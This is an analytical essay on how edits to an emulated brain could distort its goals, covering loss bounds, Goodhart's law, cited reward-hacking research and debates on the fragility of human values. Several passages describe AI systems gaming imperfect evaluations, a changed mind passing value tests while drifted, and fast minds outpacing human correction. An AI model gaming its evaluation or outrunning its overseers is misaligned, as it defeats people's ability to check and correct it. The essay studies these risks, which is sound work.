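An edit to her brain might change a weight, so that welfare and play each count 0.4. It might drop a subgoal, so that she no longer cares how her friends are doing. It might redefine a subgoal, so that she cares as much as ever about "welfare" but judges it by whether her friends look happy. Or it might reverse a sign, so that a friend's misery raises her score. In the formula, dropping a subgoal sets its weight to zero and reversing its sign makes the weight negative, but these changes can have very different consequences from a small shift in weight.

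A change in goals can transform the outcome while losing very little value by the original standard. Suppose a mind values each unit of resources spent on gardens at 0.51 and each unit spent on concert halls at 0.49, however many gardens or concert halls it already has. With 100 units, it builds only gardens and scores 51. If someone swaps the weights, it builds only concert halls. Every unit now goes to something different, but by the original weights the concert halls are worth 49, a loss of only about 4%.

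### A limit on the loss

Let U be Ruth's original goal and V her new one, on the same scale. Suppose the two scores differ by at most e on every outcome she can reach. Pursuing V then loses at most 2e by the standard of U. To prove this, let x be the best reachable outcome according to U, and y the best according to V. Then

U(y) ≥ V(y) − e ≥ V(x) − e ≥ U(x) − 2e.

The middle step holds because y scores at least as high as x under V, and the other two hold because the goals never differ by more than e. In the garden example e is 2, so the loss can't exceed 4, and the actual loss is 2.

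A more powerful mind can reach more outcomes, which can increase e, the largest disagreement over reachable outcomes. Suppose Ruth now cares about how happy her friends look. As long as she can only visit them, lend them money and tell them jokes, how happy they look and their actual welfare might differ by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the loss is at most 0.1. If she learns to edit their brains, she can make them smile all day and feel nothing. That outcome scores 1 for looking happy and 0 for welfare, so e rises to 1 and the limit no longer rules out any loss, even though neither goal has changed.

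A reward function scores what an AI system does at each step. AI researchers have proved more refined limits on the loss from optimizing the wrong reward function. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) defines a distance between two reward functions and proves that this loss shrinks to zero as the distance does. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) derives a similar limit for a newer distance.

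Simply subtracting one set of scores from another can be very misleading. If we multiply all of Ruth's scores by a millionth, and then by minus a millionth, the two lists of numbers are almost identical but express opposite preferences. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore remove differences that don't affect which plans are better, put both goals on a common scale, and only then measure the distance, d. If the new goal ranks one plan at least as high as another, switching to it loses at most

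K × (best score − worst score) × d

by the original goal, where K is a constant for the environment. They also prove a converse. If d is large, there is some pair of plans for which the new goal approves a switch that does correspondingly large harm.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version of this scale on which 0 means that two goals rank plans in nearly the same order and 1 means that they rank them in nearly the opposite order. Almost all pairs of goals are about 0.5 apart, so a goal chosen at random is very likely to be unrelated to ours rather than opposed to it.

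Skalse and colleagues tried their method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. A goal with a second, less important target came out closer to the original than a random goal did, and the reversed goal was furthest away. The estimates were noisy, though. A goal that ranked plans in the same order as the original should have scored 0 but scored about 0.9, while the reversed goal scored 1.7.

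Their proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and the distance depends on what each action does in a given environment. An emulation that gains new abilities is effectively in a new environment, so a small distance measured before the upgrade might no longer apply.

### Two goods that satiate

The 2e limit allows the loss to grow with power but doesn't imply that it will. The 2016 author thought that a slight change in weights could matter *less* to a more powerful mind if that mind could nearly max out all its subgoals at once.

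To test this, suppose a mind divides a budget B between play and other people's welfare, spending x on play and y on welfare. Both goods satiate, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before and the total approaches a ceiling:

U = ½(1 − exp(−x)) + ½(1 − exp(−y)), with x + y = B.

Spending one unit on a good achieves 63% of its maximum value, and spending five units achieves over 99%. The best plan splits the budget B evenly, which scores 0.632 when B is 2 and 0.993 when B is 10.

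If the weights change to 0.6 for play and 0.4 for welfare, the mind shifts resources until adding a little more to either good would produce the same value. This happens when 0.6 exp(−x) = 0.4 exp(−y), or x − y = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The gap is the same at both budgets. With 2 units, the mind puts about 1.2 into play and 0.8 into welfare, so welfare is noticeably lower. With 10 units, it puts in about 5.2 and 4.8, and both goods are nearly at their ceilings.

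If the mind drops welfare altogether, it spends everything on play. These are the losses by the original standard:

| Weight on welfare after the change | Loss at B = 2 | Loss at B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0076 | 0.00014 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.027 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

In this example the author is right. With five times the resources, the loss from the small change in weight shrinks by a factor of about 55, while the loss from dropping welfare more than doubles.

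The middle row is more surprising because, with a small budget, a mind that gives welfare a weight of 1% behaves just like one that doesn't care about it at all. Each unit still does more for that mind's goals when spent on play. It starts spending on welfare only when its budget passes about 4.6 units. An overseer who watched the two minds while their budgets were small couldn't tell them apart by how they spent their resources, but with 10 units one loses 18 times as much as the other.

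Even the mind that has dropped welfare produces a better outcome by the original standard as it grows, improving from 0.43 to 0.50. The loss increases because the best achievable outcome improves faster. A score of 0.50 out of a possible 0.99 is the kind of intermediate outcome that the commenter found hard to imagine.

In this case, redefining welfare is slightly worse than dropping it. If fake happiness counts as welfare and takes slightly fewer resources to produce than real happiness, the mind uses about half its budget on fake happiness, which has no value by the original standard. The loss is about 0.32 at B = 2 and 0.50 at B = 10.

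When the weight changes to 0.4, the 2e limit on the loss rises from about 0.17 at the smaller budget to 0.20 at the larger one, while the actual loss falls almost to zero. A large e means that a small loss is no longer guaranteed, but it's only weak evidence that the loss will be large.

### When goods don't satiate, or conflict

Gardens and concert halls don't satiate, so swapping their weights loses 4% whether the mind has 100 units or a galaxy's worth of resources. If the weights had been 0.6 and 0.4, the swap would lose a third at any budget. Dropping gardens entirely has the same effect as the swap, because either way the mind builds only concert halls. Without satiation, then, changing a weight can do as much damage as dropping a subgoal.

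Some cases fall in between. If we replace 1 − exp(−x) with the logarithm of x, and do the same for y, extra resources always help, but each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. Changing equal weights to 0.6 and 0.4 then does as much harm as losing 2% of the budget, however large the budget is.

A desire that never satiates can take over nearly all of a mind's resources even if its weight is tiny. Suppose a mind originally cares only about welfare, scored as 1 − exp(−y), where y is the number of units spent on welfare. It then acquires a weak desire to copy itself, so that its new goal gives welfare a weight of 0.99 and adds 0.01 for every unit spent on copies. It now spends 4.6 units on welfare and the rest on copies. With a budget of 1,000, over 99% of the resources go to something the original mind didn't want, but the loss by its standard is only 0.01, provided the copies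 don't hurt anyone. A total utilitarian would see a loss of over 99% in the same outcome if the copies' lives were worth nothing. So whether the loss is small also depends on whether the original standard satiates.

Some of a mind's wants conflict however many resources it has. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.6 to other people's freedom to make their own decisions and 0.4 to making those decisions for them. Only one side can make each decision, so the mind leaves them all to other people. If the weights swap, it makes every decision itself, and the outcome is worth a third less by the original weights. More computers don't help, because two people still can't both have the final say on the same matter. Status raises a similar problem, because people can't all outrank their neighbours even if they all have nice houses.

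### Goodhart's law and missing subgoals

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A modified emulation's goal is an imperfect measure of what the original person wanted. The two might lead to the same choice in nearly every decision the original faced, but diverge when the emulation looks for extreme ways to achieve its goal.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, though all of them draw on limited resources. A robot pursues a goal that includes only some of these attributes. The paper proves that if the robot settles on a final state, it will have pushed the others to their lowest possible level, because they use resources that it could put toward the attributes in its goal.

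Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement gives each a score of 5, for a total of 20. A system that pursues only revenue and engagement gets about 7.1 for each. If the other two scores can't go below zero, the total is about 14, a loss of 29%.

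Their main theorem reaches a much worse conclusion, that the outcome eventually falls below any given level. It needs two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. They show that the first condition holds if costs and benefits add up across attributes, each extra unit has at least some minimum cost, and its benefit relative to its cost keeps falling towards zero. Play and welfare in the budget example meet these requirements. Satiation therefore helps to make a missing subgoal disastrous, even though it made the changed weight almost harmless.

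The budget example was much milder because welfare couldn't go below zero. Suppose it can fall to −5, with negative numbers representing suffering, and the mind can spend whatever this frees up on play. With a budget of 10, a mind that gives welfare no weight pushes it down to −5 and spends 15 on play. This raises its own score by about 0.00002, but by the original standard the outcome falls from 0.50 to about −73. A mind that still gave welfare a 1% weight would instead spend 2.7 units on other people. In practice, causing suffering would rarely free up resources this easily. But a mind that gives welfare no weight will accept any amount of harm to others for any gain.

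Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the robot keeps the missing attributes exactly as they were, and its goal treats the other attributes correctly, any improvement by its own goal is also an improvement for the person. For an emulation that had lost its compassion, this restriction would be like a law against making anyone worse off. They admit that a large and unknown set of attributes is hard to protect. Alternatively, the person can keep correcting the goal before the robot goes too far, which requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for her to react.

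In 1991, the economists Holmström and Milgrom proved that workers with several tasks shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that any AI system will do the same if its evaluation covers fewer qualities than its owner cares about. An experimenter who grades emulations only on puzzles would presumably give them the same incentive, even if every copy still had all its original subgoals.

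### Rare, enormous errors

If a redefined subgoal scores most outcomes correctly but a few wildly wrong, searching through more plans can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a mind considers 1,000 plans whose true values follow a bell curve around 0, and the subgoal overrates one plan in a million by a huge and unpredictable amount. The 1,000 plans probably include no overrated ones, so the mind picks a plan about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If it considers ten million plans, about ten are overrated, and they outscore all the others. The mind then picks the most overrated plan, whose expected true value is only average.

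Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They treat the apparent score as true value plus an error, and model optimization as raising the minimum apparent score an option must have. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare, and enormous true values are much rarer, the expected true value falls back to the average of all the options as the minimum rises. If very large errors are rare enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising indefinitely. They assume in both results that the error is independent of the true value, and say this is probably false in practice.

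They also tested two open-source reward models, programs that grade a chatbot's answers, on tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too, though one test was ambiguous. There is no comparable evidence about edits to brains.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that errors are independent. If true value and error both follow bell curves, then among options whose apparent score exceeds a high threshold m, the expected true value is roughly

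m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the true value, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance. They prove this for cases where a is larger than b. The fraction is then always positive, so further optimization keeps improving the outcome. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point of apparent score brings 0.8 points of true value.

Reversing a goal's sign requires an error of minus twice the true value, so that a = 1, b = 4 and c = −2. The same fraction is then −1, so each point the mind gains on its modified goal reduces the true value by one point. This doesn't require a heavy tail, but the error has to be larger than the true value and systematically opposed to it.

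Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to occur where true value is low. Fake happiness could work this way if the most convincing fakes contain the least real happiness. Optimization then drives true value to its minimum. In one version of their example, doubling the threshold cuts the expected true value to a quarter. In another, it falls to a sixteenth even though enormous errors are rarer, because the effect depends on which outcomes the errors occur in as well as how big they are.

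The minimum in that example is zero, and in Kwa and colleagues' result, we only fall back to an average outcome. Neither is necessarily worse than extinction. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a catastrophic version in which expected value falls without limit, but that can happen only if there is no limit to how bad outcomes can be.

### Mistaking a means for an end

A goal can also go wrong when a mind starts to value a means for its own sake. Suppose a musician dislikes practising, which she scores at −1 a day, but loves performing, which she scores at +20 a day. Each concert takes a day of practice, and she then waits about 100 days for the next opportunity. Her average is 19 points every 102 days, or about 0.19 a day.

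An edit then gives her a mild liking for practice, worth +1 a day. By her new goal, her usual routine is worth 21 points every 102 days, or about 0.21 a day, while practising every day is worth 1 a day. So she practises every day and never performs again. By her original goal, that life is worth −1 a day, the worst available to her. The two goals differ by only 0.02 a day if she keeps to her old routine, but by 2 a day if she practises constantly. The 2e limit still holds, but the large difference is in the value of a life she had never considered living.

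Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove a result of this kind for a simple model with three states. If the real reward is large enough and opportunities to reach it are rare enough, treating the means even slightly as an end produces the worst possible average reward. They say this happens because the most rewarding state is hard to revisit, while an unrewarding state that leads to it is easy to stay in. The theorem covers only their small example, and they acknowledge that their definition of the mistake is probably too strict for real cases. Still, misers do treat money as an end, and an emulation selected for solving problems could easily come to value work as an end too.

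### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much a mind's goal has to say about the true goal before it's safe to optimize. They assume that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about any other. The goal then needs at least

(1 / p) × D bits.

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could achieve any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D increases with the gap between an acceptable result and the result of optimizing an arbitrary goal. If an acceptable result has a value of 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields 0.01, and p is one in a billion, the requirement is only about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. But they expect the real requirement to be prohibitive because specifying even one acceptable outcome could take terabytes.

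Learning about one outcome usually tells us something about similar ones. The paper proves a second theorem that allows for perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, and argues that the requirement would often still be enormous.

The result is worrying for someone who has to write down or teach a goal from scratch. It's less worrying for an emulation, since a human brain has something like a hundred trillion connections and the scan copies whatever the person used to judge outcomes. But having that information isn't enough, because a mind with exactly reversed values contains as much information about the original goal as a perfect copy does. Marklund and colleagues say that pursuing the reverse of the true goal would typically be far worse than the catastrophes they study. They also assume, for simplicity, that optimizing an arbitrary goal is worth at least zero on average,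 so the catastrophes they study are mostly losses of value, closer to an empty future than to one with negative value.

Their final theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, supports stopping enhancement early. However little information there is about the true goal, optimizing some goal by some limited amount does better than not optimizing at all, provided the options that look equally good beforehand actually differ. An experimenter can't use the theorem to find that amount.

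Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, identify conditions under which an agent can pass a test of its values and still be certain to push expected human value below a given level once it has enough power. They favour designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the better options instead of always taking the top one. This work seems directly relevant to the overseer who interviews a modified emulation, but to limit its optimization in this way, an emulation would have to want to settle for a merely good option or be unable to do otherwise.

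*Fidelity Regret* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models proposed designs, a low-compute simulator selected among them, and researchers scored the selections against two reference standards. As optimization increased, the loss rose from 0.558 to 0.674 by one standard but fell from 0.313 to 0.199 by the other. The designs were the same, so the difference came entirely from how the simulator's errors related to each standard.

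### Which kind of change would editing a brain cause?

The 2016 author thought it plausible that someone could make a brain much more capable without changing the format in which it encodes goals. Enhancement would then mainly change the weights on its goals. Hundreds of small random edits might well have the same effect. The hundred rounds in the earlier example ended at about the 5th percentile for compassion, where people still care about somebody. If that corresponds to halving the weight on welfare from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss is 0.057 at B = 2 and only 0.001 at B = 10. But nobody knows how scores on a compassion test translate into weights, and enough rounds in the same direction could reduce the weight on welfare to zero.

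Larger injuries sometimes look more like the loss of a subgoal than a change in its weight. The closest example is the dementia patients who broke the law and hardly cared. The patients with prefrontal damage still rejected selfish harms, so their injuries look more like a change in weight. An edit that disabled one small region could be more dangerous than many edits that slightly weakened the whole brain.

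Redefinition may be the most likely of the serious changes, because making a brain smarter changes how it understands the things it cares about. It could also happen without an edit. If Ruth runs a thousand times faster than her biological friends, a one-second smile lasts nearly 17 minutes for her. Human sympathy evolved to respond to faces and voices at normal speed, so she might gradually stop seeing her friends as people. She could still sincerely report that she cares about people as much as ever, and pass every test that involved other emulations.

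A negative weight on someone's welfare seems the least likely result of gradual drift, because the weight would have to fall to zero and then keep falling. A programming error could make it negative in a single step, but the error would probably break many other things too. However, people already have a few motives that put a negative weight on someone's welfare, such as spite, and those would only need to grow stronger.

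Even if most enhancements only change the weight on welfare, the few that remove it can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose 90% of enhancements reduce the weight from 0.5 to 0.4 and the other 10% remove it. At B = 2, the average loss is 0.027, and about three quarters of it comes from the minds that dropped welfare. At B = 10, the average loss rises to 0.049, and almost all of it comes from those minds. More power therefore increases the average loss, even though it makes 90% of enhancements practically harmless.

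Dropping welfare removes so much of the value here partly because there are only two goods. If a mind had twenty equally important goods, and enough resources to satisfy them all, dropping one would remove only about 5% of the value. But this assumes that the other nineteen are worth just as much without it.

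## Whether human values survive small changes

The last section's invented goals had a few parts whose scores were added together. Human values may not work like that. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by goals without detailed inheritance from human morality would hold "almost nothing of worth". He thinks losing any one of several parts of human value would ruin everything, though he doesn't think every change would.

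Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind that wants nearly everything humans want but doesn't get bored by repetition would find the best experience it can have and replay it until the end of time. A second mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they match anything real, so it would feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery without doing either. A third would make real discoveries but wouldn't be conscious, so nobody would enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

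One reply is that any clever mind would need something like boredom, since a mind that never tried anything new would miss better options. Yudkowsky answers that such a mind would explore only as much as it needed to. Suppose a mind has a million days to live, the quality of each new kind of day follows a bell curve around zero, and repeating a good day never spoils it. If the mind explores first and then repeats the best day it has found, it does best by exploring for about 5% of its life. With a trillion days, that share falls to about 2%.

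An emulation starts out with the human capacity for boredom, so nobody has to add it, but an employer has an obvious reason to remove it. Shulman's method of resetting workers could even produce a repetitive future without editing anyone, since a trillion copies could live through nearly the same hour.

### Adding and multiplying

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, suggests thinking of the future's value as the product of many factors. Losing one of twenty equally important goods removes only 5% of the value if we add them, as in the last section, but all of it if we multiply them. Small failures also reduce the total much more under multiplication. A future that scores 90% on each of twenty factors gets 90% of the possible value by addition but only 12% by multiplication.

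Consciousness plausibly multiplies the value of everything else, because without it nobody benefits from anything else. It is less clear whether boredom works the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether a trillion copies of one wonderful hour would be worth a trillion wonderful hours or hardly more than one. Most of the other things people care about, such as music, gardens or winning at chess, look more like items in a sum, where losing one removes only the value it adds.

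In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky picks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would be worst. He adds that if aliens had evolved just these three, we might want to be friends with them. This is fairly hopeful for anyone who wants to edit emulations, because it implies that a mind could lose or change many other qualities and still be one we might want to befriend.

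If a future's value is the product of several factors, and none of them can be negative, then losing one can reduce that value to zero but not below it. A repetitive future or an unconscious one would be a terrible waste, but neither is clearly worse than extinction.

### Faces without nostrils

Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, replied that in all these examples somebody writes a description of what humans value and forgets an item, much as a person describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system that has studied many faces also makes errors, but what it draws usually looks very much like a face. Grace guessed that learned values would have similarly mild errors and would destroy much less of the future's value than a written list would. A copied brain should do better still, provided the scan picks up whatever matters.

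Other people in the discussion objected that an optimizer looks for whatever scores highest, not for a typical face. When researchers search for the image that most excites part of an image-recognition network, they often get noise and strange repeated patterns that no person would recognize. A mind looking for the most welfare-like outcome might find something equally unrecognizable. Humans have similar weak points. Slot machines, for example, appeal strongly to part of the brain without doing the player much good. An emulation would inherit those weak points and could search a copy of its own brain for more.

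There is also no agreed way to measure a "small" change in values. One participant pointed out that two ideas can be close together in human thinking but far apart in a machine's representation of the world. This is less of a problem for an unmodified emulation, which represents the world as a human does. But a small edit to the emulation's file can greatly change the person, just as damage to a small region behind the forehead can. A later review of the discussion treated fragility, I think correctly, as a measure of sensitivity. It depends on what changes and on what the changed mind can then do, so the question "is value fragile?" has no general answer.

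Grace also questioned the assumption that the flawed mind takes over suddenly. The world already contains selfish people, badly run companies and strange political incentives, along with laws, social pressure and campaigners who push back against them. If others can keep correcting a powerful mind, the outcome depends on whether its influence grows faster than they can correct it. Emulations could be hard to correct in time. If a parliament takes two years to notice and fix a problem, an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human experiences two thousand years in which it can make the problem worse. Other emulations could supervise at the same speed, but this would help only if they don't share the problem.

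### Would a decent stranger do any better?

One woman thinks a life of pure pleasure would be wonderful, and her kind and sensible brother thinks it would be a waste. Hardly anyone believes that handing him the future would be a disaster by her standards, nearly as bad as handing it to a machine with random goals. Yet that would follow if every small difference in values became ruinous once someone had enough power.

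In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from the Goodhart argument that a slightly wrong goal can lead a very powerful mind to an option no better than a random one. The argument doesn't depend on the mind being a machine or on the error being a particular size, so it seems to apply to people too.

He notices that some of his friends would be content with the futures in Yudkowsky's examples, such as endless repetition of the best experience or bliss inside a simulation. If they still thought so after careful reflection, they'd be about as dangerous to Yudkowsky's values as a machine that only made paperclips. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, are another example. They often read the same books and give to similar charities, but with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss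 and the negative utilitarians might prefer to empty it.

Suppose we accept the conclusion that other people's values really are ruinous under great power. Then giving great power to an unedited emulation of a good friend is already a catastrophe, and editing her can hardly make things worse. Carlsmith points out that a person's own values also change a little when she reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion, so by the same reasoning she can't trust her later self either, and only "this precise person-moment" is fit to rule. He doesn't hold this view or attribute it to Yudkowsky, but he thinks some common assumptions about AI risk push toward it. Accepting the conclusion gives us a reason to keep absolute power away from everyone, but almost no reason to prefer unmodified emulations to modified ones.

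The alternative is to deny that small differences are ruinous. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than paperclips. If differences between people are tolerable, some drift should be too, and we can estimate how much from the earlier invented example. Two people chosen at random differ in compassion by about 1.13 standard deviations on average. The experimenter's emulation loses 0.016 standard deviations of compassion a round, so it takes about 70 rounds to move that far from its original. On traits unrelated to ability, 70 rounds of chance changes produce a spread of about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with about 1.4 for differences between strangers. By these measures, the enhanced emulation is still more like its original than a stranger would be.

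That comparison understates the risk from a modified emulation, because strangers differ within a shared design. Almost everyone has some capacity for boredom, sympathy and shame, and evolution has tested the combinations in which these traits occur. Random edits can break something that nearly all people share, and a scale based on differences among people may not capture that damage. A stranger isn't a very safe standard either, since some people, such as Stalin, do enormous harm when they have power.

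We also need to explain why differences between decent people would be harmless if those people had great power. One possible explanation is that everyone would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has properly defended. Another is the satiation argument, which holds that people's selfish wants are easy to satisfy, leaving most resources for kinder purposes. This argument works for emulations only if editing hasn't given them a desire that can never be satisfied.

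A better explanation, which Carlsmith develops in later work on value fragility, is that many people care about how things go by other people's standards, which he calls niceness. A woman who loves opera doesn't usually want to force it on her neighbours. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so if she owned it all, she could give one to every living person and keep more than 90% for opera. Total utilitarians might strongly object to the waste, but most of her neighbours would be delighted.

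If niceness explains why we could survive each other's rule, then it matters much more than the rest of a person's values. An emulation that came to prefer chess to opera would be as safe as before, but one that stopped caring what its neighbours want would be dangerous even if its tastes stayed the same. Niceness can also fail more subtly, because a mind that wants its neighbours to get what they want could edit them to want something easy to provide.

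### What keeps the peace now

Everyday life makes differences in values look safer than they are. Carlsmith points out that people coexist partly because nobody has to find out what anyone else would do as an all-powerful dictator. Courts, elections and rival powers prevent anyone from gaining that much power. Much of the agreement we see is also about means rather than ends. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that people with very different aims all want health, wealth and freedom, since these are useful for almost anything. Once technology has supplied plenty of all three, people have to decide what to use them for, and they may no longer agree.

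Some apparent agreement comes from pressure. In 1890, after a long campaign by the United States government against polygamy, the president of the Mormon church reported a divine revelation and the church gave up the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. An emulation that had no one to fear and didn't need to trade with anyone would face no such pressure.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay countered that if adding powerful beings with different values were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too, because every newborn reduces our share of power. Yet few people would rather live in a world of 800 million than one of eight billion. The reader allowed that the details matter, especially whether the newcomers are warlike or band together against everyone else.

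This shows that differences in values can be harmless, and even profitable, where people trade and nobody dominates. It is weak evidence about what would happen under a dictator. It may also be weak evidence about emulations, because we benefit from strangers largely by buying what they make, and a group that can copy its own surgeons, plumbers and composers has less need of anyone else's. Such a group might still trade with humans if trading were easier than taking what they own, or if it cared about their rights.

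Having many powers instead of one doesn't guarantee a good result. In his later work, Carlsmith says he hasn't found a convincing explanation of how competition or a balance of power would help someone whose values have no share of the power, though people often expect it to soften the problem. If a thousand emulated lineages all lose their sympathy, dividing the galaxy among them doesn't restore it. A balance of power helps most if at least one strong group still cares about people and can defend them.

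### How small is the target?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "mostly-great" future has at least half the value of a best feasible one, and a "near-best" future, or eutopia, has at least 90%. They argue that only a narrow range of likely futures is even mostly great.

They test this on a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, very happy and free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature flourishes, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. This future could still miss most of the value it might have had, even though it sounds like a success on almost any view. If value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives, a civilization that stays around one star achieves a tiny fraction of what one spread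 across billions of stars could. If only pleasure matters, people's complicated lives use resources that could have produced far more of it. If friendship and knowledge matter as well, filling the universe with machines that only feel bliss would leave out much of what is valuable.

Emulations raise some of these problems more sharply than other futures do. Society might let people own them like ordinary software, so that they live much worse lives than they could have. It might instead give every copy a vote, in which case whoever copies themselves fastest would soon control the government. Short-lived copies also pose a problem for "critical-level" theories, on which adding a life improves an outcome only if the life's total wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold. If the threshold is the wellbeing in one good year, a happy copy that exists for forty minutes falls far below it, so adding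 that copy makes the outcome worse. On this theory, a trillion such copies could make the future worse than extinction even if none of them suffered. The result changes if we treat each copy as an episode in one long life, like a morning the original has forgotten, rather than as a separate life.

A future can miss most of the possible value and still be far better than extinction. If common-sense utopia lasts a billion years and people live to a hundred, it contains 10¹⁸ lives, about ten million times as many as there have been so far. That is only one part in 10³⁴ of Bostrom's 10⁵² possible lives, but the lives would still matter to the people living them. A contributor to *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* similarly argues that even if a future achieves only a hundred-thousandth of what is possible, its joy and freedom would be entirely real.

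An emulation that stayed nice but lost its ambition might well produce an intermediate outcome like common-sense utopia. It might also build a smaller, stranger version in which much of life is spent playing chess.

Yudkowsky's claim is stronger than Moorhouse and MacAskill's. He expects that if human values aren't passed on intact, the result will be dull and pointless, and we wouldn't mourn its loss. They allow that a future well short of mostly great could be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms", so evidence for their claim isn't evidence for his.

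Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by the gambles we should accept, so a future worth less than 60% of eutopia is worse than a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction. For someone who only counts happy lives, even a one-in-a-billion chance of 10⁵² lives beats a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people will reject that bet. They probably don't value extra lives in strict proportion to their number, and may regard common-sense utopia as nearly as good as a future can get. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but reply that it's surprisingly hard to write down a plausible moral theory on which common-sense utopia is that good, even when the theory puts an upper limit on value.

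A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of aircraft. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but there are many aircraft because engineers aimed at flight. People might aim at the best future in the same way if they came to agree on what it was, or if those with different ideals struck bargains. Forethought thinks the second route, through partial agreement and trade, is more likely.

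The paper argues that reflection alone probably would not lead everyone to the same values. Two people who start at the same place and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Most people have done only a little moral reflection so far, and uploads that rewrite themselves in a million different ways would move much further from where they started. This worry applies even if nothing goes wrong with the edits.

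MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1% of what it could be, and now says 5% to 10%. In Forethought's *Better Futures* he puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%. Taking 80% and 10% as round figures, the expected value of our current path is about 8% of the best possible future. A project run by modified emulations that guaranteed survival would match this if its future were worth 8 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 100. A moderately damaged emulation might therefore improve on what we can realistically expect, as long as it carries no serious risk of an outcome worse than extinction, even though almost any drift in values looks disastrous compared with the best possible future.

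### A mind that is glad it changed

A change in values can be an improvement. A man who grew up despising foreigners may get to know some and stop. He has learned something, and his younger self might have changed his mind too after the same experiences. Yudkowsky allows for this in *Value is Fragile*. He says that people abandon old rules because of some higher standard they already hold, and that any standard for telling improvement from decay has to exist in our own brains. On that account, a change counts as reflection if the earlier mind, by its own standards, would approve of the reasons for it. It counts as corruption if something else caused it, such as a faulty edit, and the earlier mind would reject it by those standards.

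Suppose that after an enhancement, Ruth no longer cares more about her friends than about anyone else. She says she's glad, because favouring her friends was a prejudice and strangers need her help more. Many serious philosophers have reached similar conclusions. But an edit that damaged her capacity for attachment could also lead her to say this sincerely.

Her being glad is very weak evidence that she changed by reflection. Suppose 95% of people who change by reflection are glad afterwards, and so are 90% of those whose values an edit has corrupted. If we thought the two explanations equally likely before we asked her, her answer raises the probability of reflection only from 50% to about 51%. The reason, as Yudkowsky explains, is that once a value has gone, nothing left in the mind would make the person want it back.

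Emulation allows a better test than asking. Ruth's file from before the enhancement still exists, so researchers could wake a hundred unmodified copies and give them a year with the same books, facts and conversations the enhanced Ruth had. If sixty of them also stop favouring their friends, the arguments can probably cause the change without the edit. If only two do, the edit is the more likely cause. The copies would have to consent, and someone would have to decide what happened to them afterwards.

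The modified Ruth may have reached her conclusion by reasoning that her earlier self can't follow. Researchers could compare her with other copies that became equally clever through different edits. If they agreed with her, that would be some evidence that greater intelligence led them to that conclusion, though weaker evidence if most ways of raising intelligence also weaken attachment. She should not be the one to explain her reasons to the unmodified copies, because she may be clever enough to persuade them of anything. Researchers could check for this by having her argue the opposite view to a second group. If she persuades just as many of them, the experiment has measured only her skill at arguing.

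Greater intelligence alone won't reliably fix corrupted values. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at goals. An engineer who miscalculates the strength of a bridge can learn from its collapse, but no similar failure corrects her if she stops caring about her friends. Someone who believes that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral facts and want to act on them can worry less, because on that view a brilliant emulation that disagrees with us may be right.

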